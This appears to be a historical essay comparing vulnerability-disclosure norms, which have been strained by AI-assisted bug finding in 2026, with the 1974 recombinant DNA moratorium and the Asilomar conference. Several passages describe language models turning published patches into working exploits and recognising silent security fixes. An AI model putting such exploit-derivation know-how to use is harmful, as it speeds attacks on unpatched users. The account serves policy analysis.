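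In 2009 Miller and two friends held up a cardboard sign reading "No More Free Bugs" at a conference. Many researchers did stop reporting bugs, but the protest didn't work. About nine months later, Miller concluded that companies were happy not to receive reports, because issuing fewer patches made their software look more secure. Competition from other buyers and the hackers companies had hired seem to have persuaded companies to change. Katie Moussouris started Microsoft's first bug bounties in 2013 and helped the Pentagon set up its own in 2016. Goerzen and Coleman credit her, among others, with bringing hackers' practices into companies and government.

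### The 90-day deadline

In 2010 Microsoft began calling its preferred procedure "coordinated disclosure" instead of "responsible disclosure", a term critics had long disliked because it implied that everyone else was irresponsible. Coordinated disclosure generally means telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or a deadline, though Microsoft's version had no fixed deadline. Coordination could work very well when everybody cooperated. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Sixteen people met secretly at Microsoft's headquarters, and several vendors released patches on the same day, thirteen days before details of the flaw leaked.

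For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose when flaws were disclosed. According to Project Zero (2019), the company's team of full-time bug hunters, many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team, founded in 2014, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's patch was due, and Microsoft complained. The next month the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a fix. Google (2015) extended the 90-day deadline to the rest of the company and noted that Yahoo already used the same deadline and that the Zero Day Initiative allowed 120 days.

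By July 2025 Project Zero had tracked 2,131 flaws under its deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years. These are the team's own figures, and they don't show how fast vendors would have been without the deadline. Project Zero also acknowledged that some companies prioritized its reports over other people's, so part of the gain may have come from slower work on flaws that had no deadline.

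The team defended publishing an unfixed flaw by arguing that few attackers could use the information. Turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of extra work, and anyone able to do that work could find a flaw of their own. Hardly anybody was in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a report but not to find a flaw themselves. The argument was reasonable in 2019, but it depended on attackers needing skill.

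### Standards and laws

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, issued in 2014, covers how a vendor should receive reports of flaws and announce fixes. Microsoft worked on it, and Moussouris was one of its editors. The standard is voluntary, but it gave lawyers and officials something to cite.

A researcher who followed the informal rules could still end up in court. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, at the DEF CON hacker conference because his employer sold a program that unlocked Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors charged him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its tickets at the same conference. The students had met with the authority, but only a couple of weeks before the conference. Their slides ended up online after the authority attached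 them to its complaint.

Researchers eventually got some written protection. In 2015, after computer scientists petitioned for it, the Librarian of Congress exempted good-faith security research from part of copyright law. In May 2022 the Justice Department used almost the same definition when it told prosecutors not to bring charges for such research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 hacking law. The definition requires researchers to work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and to use the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort money doesn't count. These terms are close to the code Goodfellow described in 1983, and their wording can be traced from the researchers' petition to the prosecutors' instructions. The protection is limited, since companies can still sue, states can still prosecute, and a later administration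 can withdraw the policy.

The European Union went further with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which puts duties on the manufacturers of most products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn a national emergency team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure, provide an address for reports and publish details of the flaws they have fixed. The preamble recommends bug bounties because flaws fetch high prices on the black market.

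Reporting to governments was never part of the hackers' norms. In October 2023 more than fifty security specialists signed an open letter against a proposed duty to report flaws to governments. They feared that officials would accumulate a stock of unfixed flaws that spies would try to steal and governments might use themselves. Lawmakers kept the duty but let the emergency teams delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

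### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

The law came into force just as the assumptions behind coordinated disclosure were failing. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, security analyst Himanshu Anand describes reporting a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learning that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. With a language model's help, he also turned a published patch for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour, a task that used to take experienced people days.

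Later that month Theori, a security firm, published Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of almost any Linux system released since 2017. Its AI tool had found the flaw in a scan that took about an hour, and within days Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers. A fix was already public, but nobody had given a usable warning to the distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users. A developer of the kernel, the core of the operating system, replied that his team had given the flaw a severity score, which it rarely did. Solar Designer (2026), who runs the distributions' private mailing list, found that the team had scored 168 flaws that same day. Copy Fail got 7.8, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8.

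That part was caused by incompatible policies at the kernel's security team and the distributions, not by AI. Researchers had to tell the security team first, wait for a fix and only then write to the distributions. For this reason Qualys, a security company, had announced in March that it would stop notifying the distributions, even though they had tested its patches and prepared updates in advance.

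Copy Fail's publication led Hyunwoo Kim to a related flaw, later named Dirty Frag, which he reported on 30 April after seeing that the repairs were insufficient. Kuan-Ting Chen reported it independently nine hours later (jefftk, 2026, *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*). As usual, the kernel developers published the fix without saying why it mattered and explained the danger only to a closed group. The distributions had an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet, until 12 May, but somebody published an exploit on 7 May. Kim then released his own account at the maintainers' request, before any distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

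A hacker called SiCk said the same day that he had built one of the exploits in circulation. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), he explained that he had read the public repair after another developer pointed out its resemblance to Copy Fail, and that he hadn't known about the embargo. He told Open Source For You that "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". His exploit may not have been the one that ended the embargo, since The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that nobody knew who had published first. Either way, the embargo depended on outsiders not noticing a repair that anyone could read. jefftk gave the repair to three AI models, and all three immediately identified it as a security fix. With the description removed, one rated it as certainly a security fix, one as likely and one as unlikely. This was a quick test with no control group,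 but running such a check on every change to Linux would cost very little.

### Do embargoes still work?

The day before Copy Fail became public, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) to a security mailing list. He wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with AI, and to stop working on such flaws in secret. His teams were struggling with the number of reports, and the strain was causing leaks. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with the repairs. Many more people could help if he made reports public on arrival.

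Dahlman (2026) replied that a flaw somebody can find by running a small free model on a home computer isn't much of a secret, but one that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find may be. He also thought that AI was speeding up discovery much more than repair, and that making every report public immediately would only interrupt the few people able to write the fixes. Some of Stanley's colleagues agreed that embargoes were still worth keeping. Stanley decided for the time being to use them only when necessary.

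The kernel's maintainers went further. In May Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, complained that the private security list had become nearly unmanageable because people using the same tools kept reporting the same bugs. He wrote that bugs detected by AI were "pretty much by definition not secret". According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often reported such a bug on the same day. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, noted that maintainers of the software behind internet names seemed to be reaching the same view.

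Torvalds's argument is strongest for flaws that many people are finding at once. Those flaws are a biased sample, because maintainers get no duplicate reports of a flaw that only one person has found. Independent discovery isn't new. Pedram Amini, who helped found the Zero Day Initiative, remembered three researchers in different parts of the world submitting the same bug at about the same time. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much more often this happens now.

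The organisations that report the most flaws have shortened their disclosure deadlines. Project Zero had been giving vendors 90 days, plus 30 days after a fix for users to install it. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish 90 days after its report, whether or not a patch existed. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Vendors had warned her that an immediate cut might make some of them stop trying to meet the deadline. She dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of safety. The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer had time to argue with vendors over whether each one counted as fixed.

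Three days later Anthropic cut its own disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. It had already given selected companies early access to a model unusually good at finding flaws, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same main reason as Silvanovich, that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. If Silvanovich is right about how fast attackers read patches, that wait mostly keeps the details from defenders.

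Neither policy does much to help the people who have to write the fixes, many of them volunteers. Anthropic offers free scans and suggested patches, and says it will agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them large batches of reports. It had also struggled to keep its old deadline. In November it still had not published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

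## Recombinant DNA: the researchers' moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA researchers agreed to pause some of their work within three years of the first objection to it, whereas hackers argued for decades over how to report a flaw. Biologists had recently found enzymes that cut DNA at particular places and others that joined the pieces. They could put a gene from one organism into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium passed the plasmid on whenever it divided, so biologists could grow as many copies of the gene as they liked. In time, bacteria might also make insulin or other human hormones.

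Biologists usually did this work in *Escherichia coli*, which they had studied for decades. It was a worrying choice for dangerous experiments because strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A harmful gene that escaped from a laboratory in *E. coli* might spread in ways nobody could predict or reverse.

### Berg's halted experiment

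Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40's DNA into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy it. The virus caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. It had also contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in monkey kidney cells. In 1971 it was still unclear whether those batches had caused cancer in the several million people who received them. By 1973 virologists had seen no sign of extra cancers in that group.

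That June, Mertz described her plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that she would be putting a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in people. Pollack later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg dismissed the worry at first, but then consulted other scientists. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes his visit to virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They met in a building dedicated to scientists who had caught fatal diseases through their work. That autumn Berg told his co-workers that they should postpone putting the SV40 hybrid into bacteria.

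According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had never planned to put his hybrids into bacteria deliberately. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows in detail that Mertz had planned to. She gave up more than Berg, who still published the joining of SV40 to bacterial DNA, which contributed to his Nobel Prize. Mertz already had doubts about genetic engineering and told him she wouldn't continue.

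In 1972 Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI, from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco, leaves "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, so that pieces from any two organisms join easily. Mertz used the method to join SV40 to a plasmid. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had put the result into *E. coli*, and she answered that she had destroyed it in a steam steriliser. Although she did not do the experiment, she and Davis published the method, which made it much easier for others to do.

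Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was reluctant to share his hybrid viruses containing SV40 genes unless recipients acknowledged the possible hazard and agreed to precautions. In August 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis of several ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month, but he kept pressing his superiors to require a written agreement from recipients, which the NIH eventually did.

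In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses. They found no proof that any virus under discussion caused human cancer. Francis Black of Yale argued that, if the research helped to control cancer, even five or ten deaths might be "a small price". Berg compared doing nothing about the risk to Russian roulette. He had his staff's blood tested for antibodies to SV40. Everybody had them, so the virus had clearly been getting into people, though nobody had fallen ill.

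### A method many laboratories could use

Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, studied plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In March 1973 he and Boyer used EcoRI to cut and join two such plasmids, and grew the combined plasmid in *E. coli*. Berg's pause covered only tumour viruses. Yi argues that the pause gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity, because the people closest to doing the experiment had stopped.

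Cohen wanted to say nothing until they had published, but Boyer described the work in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting in New Hampshire. One listener said, "Now we can combine any DNA." Berg's group had relied on the wide range of enzymes in Stanford's biochemistry department, whereas the new method needed only a few ingredients. Boyer's laboratory had already shared EcoRI with others, and Time's *Doomsday* describes biologists scrambling to find more useful plasmids and enzymes. The work still needed a trained biologist, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for an AI safety institute, concludes that anyone in the field who wanted to make a risky organism suddenly could.

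Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee and to publish their request. In an early draft of the letter, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that some of the hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous". The version that *Science* printed that September used the weaker phrase "may prove hazardous" and also acknowledged that the experiments might advance knowledge and improve health.

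Before the Academy's committee met, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step in using a gene. Berg did not know about the experiment until it was finished, and he was upset. The experiment showed that bacteria could copy animal genes as well as bacterial ones, which made the hazards harder to list.

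### The Berg letter

The Academy asked Singer who should lead the committee, and she suggested Berg. He and six colleagues met at MIT on 17 April 1974. Berg later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. That July they did so in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), usually called the Berg letter. Eleven people signed it, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer.

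They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. The first was making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that those strains didn't already have. This included plasmids combining resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature. Cohen had recently moved a resistance gene from another species into *E. coli*, which is close to what he was now agreeing not to do. The second type, which included the experiment Mertz had abandoned, was linking DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

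The signers were much milder about putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They advised researchers not to undertake such experiments "lightly", because many animal cells contain DNA sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. Morrow's frog experiment would have been permissible.

They also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards, develop ways of keeping the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", that few data existed, and that their advice would delay or perhaps end some worthwhile experiments.

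Some colleagues thought the signers had gone too far. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, was annoyed partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from its version of the statement, which made his long-standing research look banned. He replied that he wished the statement had been "presented less pompously". Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama thought the signers hadn't gone far enough in some respects. He pledged to stop the type 1 experiments he was doing and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum about the dangers of *E. coli*.

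### The conference of February 1975

The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, again at Asilomar. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Other accounts give slightly different numbers. The organisers invited people who used or planned to use the technique and experts who could help judge its hazards, and Berg settled the final list. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

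Three working groups had been asked to prepare proposals. The group on plasmids produced a long, cautious report that classified experiments by their danger. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they had to admit that they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such categorical restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The group on animal viruses wrote only two pages and proposed that most of the work go ahead under existing rules for cancer viruses. Lewis alone dissented, because he wanted researchers to wait until they had safer carriers for the DNA.

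Four lawyers attended, and three of them spoke on the last evening. One was Roger Dworkin of Indiana University. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), Dworkin recalls telling the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. He also discussed compensation for injured laboratory workers and the federal workplace safety law, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. This was elementary to lawyers, but it frightened the scientists, and some thought he was against the research, although he was trying to help. He advised them to err on the side of too much self-regulation if they wanted to avoid control by others.

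The organisers wrote their statement that night, and several told Dworkin the next day that the legal session had strongly influenced it. Dworkin had spoken at the session and was not a neutral judge, but Time also reported that the "shock treatment" worked, and Fredrickson believed the session made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The lawyers probably did more to get the statement accepted than to shape it, since the idea of matching experiments to precautions came from working groups that had begun months earlier.

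### Matching experiments to containment

The conference combined two kinds of containment, or ways of keeping an organism from spreading. Physical containment uses barriers such as safety cabinets and airlocks. Biological containment uses a host bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory and a vector (the plasmid or virus that carries the new DNA) that can't move into other hosts. Biological containment wasn't a new idea, but the British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for it so enthusiastically that a group of researchers stayed up that night designing a safer vector.

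In the published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Level of risk | Laboratory | Host and vector | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing ones | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Also no pipetting by mouth, staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | Existing ones for most work, safer ones as they became available | DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded animals, in the safest host available |
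| Moderate | Also gloves, and air pressure that keeps air from flowing out | Only ones much less able to multiply outside the laboratory | Most animal virus DNA; unsorted DNA from mammals and birds |
| High | Also airlocks, showers, treated air and waste | Only rigorously tested ones that can't grow elsewhere | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage |

Some experiments remained off limits "at this time". Researchers were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms or DNA containing toxin genes, and were not to grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

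The new scheme let researchers work with animal virus DNA again, under moderate containment, but it was stricter than the Berg letter about DNA from mammals. The letter had only asked researchers to weigh those experiments carefully, while the scheme required moderate containment and a weakened host. Nobody had such hosts yet, so some laboratories had to keep waiting after the moratorium ended. Berg and colleagues expected the hosts "in the near future" and thought they could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". According to Grace, the weakened bacteria later turned out to be hardier than their makers had believed.

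The participants received the statement at 8:30 on the last morning and had to finish by noon. Brenner proposed a vote on whether work should proceed with safeguards, and the motion passed easily. The details were harder to settle, with people offering amendments faster than others could write them down. One scientist protested that his group's report had "been prostituted". As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said that they had also voted against it. Cohen said he couldn't support something without seeing its wording. Lederberg complained of being "railroaded" and had warned earlier that such recommendations might become legislation.

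Three of the dissenters, Watson, Cohen and Lederberg, worried about too much restriction or about the procedure. The critics who wanted tighter control were absent. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the research wisely by themselves and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Dworkin says that the organisers invited their opponents, who chose to stay away, but Yi reports that the organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer of MIT, a prominent member of Science for the People, and in the end did not. Either way, the near-unanimous vote is weak evidence of what a wider group would have accepted.

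The vote had an immediate effect, however. The next day the NIH's new advisory committee, which the Berg letter had requested, met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The statement also became the basis of the NIH's 1976 guidelines. The evidence that practitioners shaped a rule is clearer here than in most cases.

### What the organisers left out

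David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, one of which was the genetic engineering of human beings. He thought it would drag the discussion into ethics and politics. It was also the subject that worried many people outside the laboratory. The history *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that the phrase "human genetic engineering" was in wide use by 1973 and had dark associations. Berg had met the same worry in 1971 at a summer school in Sicily. According to one account, young Europeans there argued about human engineering until midnight while he tried to steer them towards health hazards.

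Baltimore also said that the technology was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting wasn't designed to deal with weapons. The plasmid group had thought military use was perhaps the greatest danger, and wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against it. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that on the last morning, some participants tried to add that certain experiments should never be done. Baltimore answered that opinion was split because some people considered it a question about the right of free inquiry. Berg offered a compromise, that some experiments shouldn't be done with the containment "available today". Both the call for a treaty and the idea of a permanent ban were dropped.

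Commerce wasn't on the agenda either. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, had noticed a May 1974 *New York Times* article about the frog experiment. That November, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the Berg letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign papers saying they weren't inventors, and Morrow wrote to Berg about it a month before the conference. Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Most participants didn't hear of the patent application. The university's lawyer said Cohen and Boyer wouldn't profit personally, but a year later Boyer co-founded Genentech, a company built on the technique.

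Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, defended the conference's narrow agenda on the grounds that misuse and the ethics of altering humans were still far off, whereas researchers were already planning experiments that might make people ill. This is a fair reason for leaving out human genetic engineering, and a three-day meeting that barely agreed on laboratory rules might have agreed on nothing if it had taken on more. The argument works poorly for patents, since Stanford had already applied for one.

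### Why researchers complied

Berg wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed", the National Library of Medicine uses the same words, and Grace also found that people universally heeded it. These probably aren't independent findings, and nobody inspected laboratories. But there is good reason to believe them, because biologists earned credit by publishing first. Publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation, and keeping it secret would have done little for a biologist's career.

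The field was also small. Its leaders knew one another, and several of the people most able to do the experiments had signed the Berg letter. A researcher who stopped could see that his main rivals had stopped too. Funding was concentrated as well. The NIH paid for most of the American work and supported some laboratories in Europe, while the Medical Research Council was the main funder of British laboratories. The NIH had no rule to enforce in 1974, but researchers who depended on its grants had reason not to ignore a request that the Academy had endorsed.

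Most people also gave up little during the pause. It lasted seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975, covered two types of experiment and came with a promised meeting to reconsider it. Cohen and Boyer could go on with much of their work. Nobody knows whether scientists would have kept complying for a second or third year, especially once companies were racing to make insulin.

The effect of legal fears is harder to judge. The lawyers' talk about liability can't explain why researchers stopped in 1974, because it came on the second-to-last day of the 1975 conference. Fear of legislation may have mattered earlier. Dworkin repeatedly heard participants say that they had to avoid outside control, and Berg later wrote that they had a stake in not letting others set the rules. This fear explains the vote at Asilomar better than it explains the seven-month pause before it. All of these pressures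 were present at once, so we can't tell from this episode which of them a moratorium needs.

Before the Asilomar conference met, the Soviet Union had begun a secret military project called FERMENT to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. Its scientists didn't need American grants or credit for published discoveries, so pressure through funding or publication didn't affect them. Soviet delegates attended the conference, and at the end one of them said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

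The treaty that the plasmid group wanted already existed in a general form. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. An American arms control official told Baltimore that it covered the development of new biological weapons, and the convention's members agreed in 1980 that this included weapons made with recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had signed the convention but continued its biological weapons programme anyway, so a sentence in the Asilomar statement would probably not have stopped it.

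## What became of the recombinant DNA rules after 1976

The Asilomar statement served as interim rules for sixteen months while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned it into detailed guidelines. The new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, whose 14 members were all scientists, drafted them. An early draft was looser than the statement in places. Other biologists protested, and the committee tightened it before adopting a proposal in December 1975.

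Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH in the summer of 1975. He could have issued rules for his own grantees without consulting anybody, but he held a public hearing. In *Recombinant DNA and Genetic Experimentation* he recalls that many people resented the hearing. He also recalls that he had barely heard of the enzymes that cut DNA when the issue first reached him. He sent the objections to the committee drafting the guidelines, which he issued on 23 June 1976.

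The NIH guidelines kept the conference's method of matching each experiment to precautions, but they were stricter than the statement they replaced, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They sorted laboratories into four classes, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. They sorted host bacteria into three classes, EK1 to EK3, by how poorly the bacteria survived outside the laboratory. They also banned some experiments and required each university to have a biosafety committee to oversee the work.

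The guidelines covered the NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and the agency expected but did not require others to adopt them (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies soon did. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because scientists would accept them more readily and the NIH could revise them quickly, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Researchers who ignored the guidelines could lose their funding. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency that paid for most of the research shouldn't also regulate it.

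Companies had no such funding to lose. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies compelled them to comply. However, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, and *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), by an NIH official, both describe compliance as voluntary. Talbot reported that 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees with the agency. Companies also asked permission to grow more than ten litres of bacteria making insulin or growth hormone, although they did not have to. They had reason to cooperate because they feared lawsuits and would need Food and Drug Administration approval for their medicines. Grace concludes that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. But there were no routine inspections to confirm this, and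 a company that ignored the rules was unlikely to have registered.

### The Cambridge dispute

On the day Fredrickson issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard should do the research. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and a local weekly had just run a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened by telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, according to MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months.

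The council also wanted a citizens' board to study the question. Some people suggested mixing supporters, opponents and neutral residents, but the city manager told the council he had rejected this because he thought it would set members against one another (City of Cambridge (1976)). He chose people with no stake in the matter, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a doctor, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. Another member was Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of urban policy who later became one of Asilomar's best-known critics. Talbot says none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

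Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for another 25, and unanimously decided that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council agreed, 9–0, on 7 February 1977. Vellucci tried to get a complete ban, then voted with the others.

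The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. It required P3 experiments to use weakened bacteria of at least class EK2 and banned more hazardous experiments. Laboratories had to try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers' intestines. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure, and a city committee could visit the laboratories.

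The Cambridge board is the best available check on whether the scientists at Asilomar had been too lenient with themselves. Its members had no careers at stake, studied the question for much longer than Asilomar's three days, and came to nearly the same answer. That answer wasn't independent, though, because the board started from the NIH guidelines and, according to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research made the more polished case.

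### Why Congress passed nothing

Several other towns, New York State and Maryland adopted similar rules, and biologists feared a patchwork of local restrictions. A federal law therefore looked likely early in 1977. A committee of federal agencies recommended one to cover private industry, and many researchers asked Congress for uniform national rules. Zimmerman, a member of the House health subcommittee's staff, says in the paper *The Recombinant DNA Act* that nobody ever disputed using the NIH guidelines as the safety standards. By Talbot's count, members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year and heard more than 100 witnesses. None of the bills reached the floor of either chamber.

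One reason was that scientists disliked other provisions in the bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member national commission with a majority of non-biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Scientists were also becoming less worried about the danger. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* found that some of the people who had first raised the alarm were now trying to block the strictest provisions. Roy Curtiss, who had once sent colleagues 16 pages about the dangers of *E. coli*, wrote to the NIH that April with evidence for loosening the guidelines. In June, 137 people at the annual Gordon Conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Four years earlier, participants in a Gordon Conference had asked for the study that led to the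 moratorium.

The other big dispute was whether federal law should override local rules in places like Cambridge. University administrators wanted an override, and environmental groups lobbied against it. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard withdrew its support for the House bill after an amendment weakened the override, and that a committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Zimmerman wrote that many amendments on minor procedures slowed the bills until they stalled. He also blamed scientists for misunderstanding administrative law, but he was defending legislation he had worked on.

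In 1978 House members proposed a simpler bill that would have extended the safety requirements to everyone for two years, with fines of $5,000. Fredrickson called it "the most promising solution yet proposed", but it never reached the floor. Paul Berg, who had organised the moratorium, told Grace that legislators lost interest in restricting the research once they saw its commercial prospects.

### How the rules loosened

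Most biologists came to think the NIH guidelines had become less necessary. In June 1977 experts on intestinal bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They had far more experience with organisms that cause epidemics than the plasmid group at Asilomar had. According to Talbot, they agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA couldn't turn it into a pathogen. K-12 came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since.

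The historian Susan Wright later argued that this consensus was narrower than later summaries suggested. The participants agreed that K-12 wouldn't cause an epidemic, but some still worried that it could pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut. This is a serious objection, because the original fear was partly about bacteria swapping genes.

Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH ran the most direct test. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. This was close to the experiment that Robert Pollack had objected to in 1971. The mice didn't catch the virus. The results, published in 1979, were reassuring about tumour viruses in the K-12 strain, though the experiment covered only one virus in one species.

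The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially in December 1978, when it lowered the precautions for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. This was four months before the agency proposed its formal programme for assessing risks, so the decision rested mostly on expert judgment and on several years without an accident. The revision also expanded the advisory committee to 25 members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health, and required each local committee to include two people from outside the institution.

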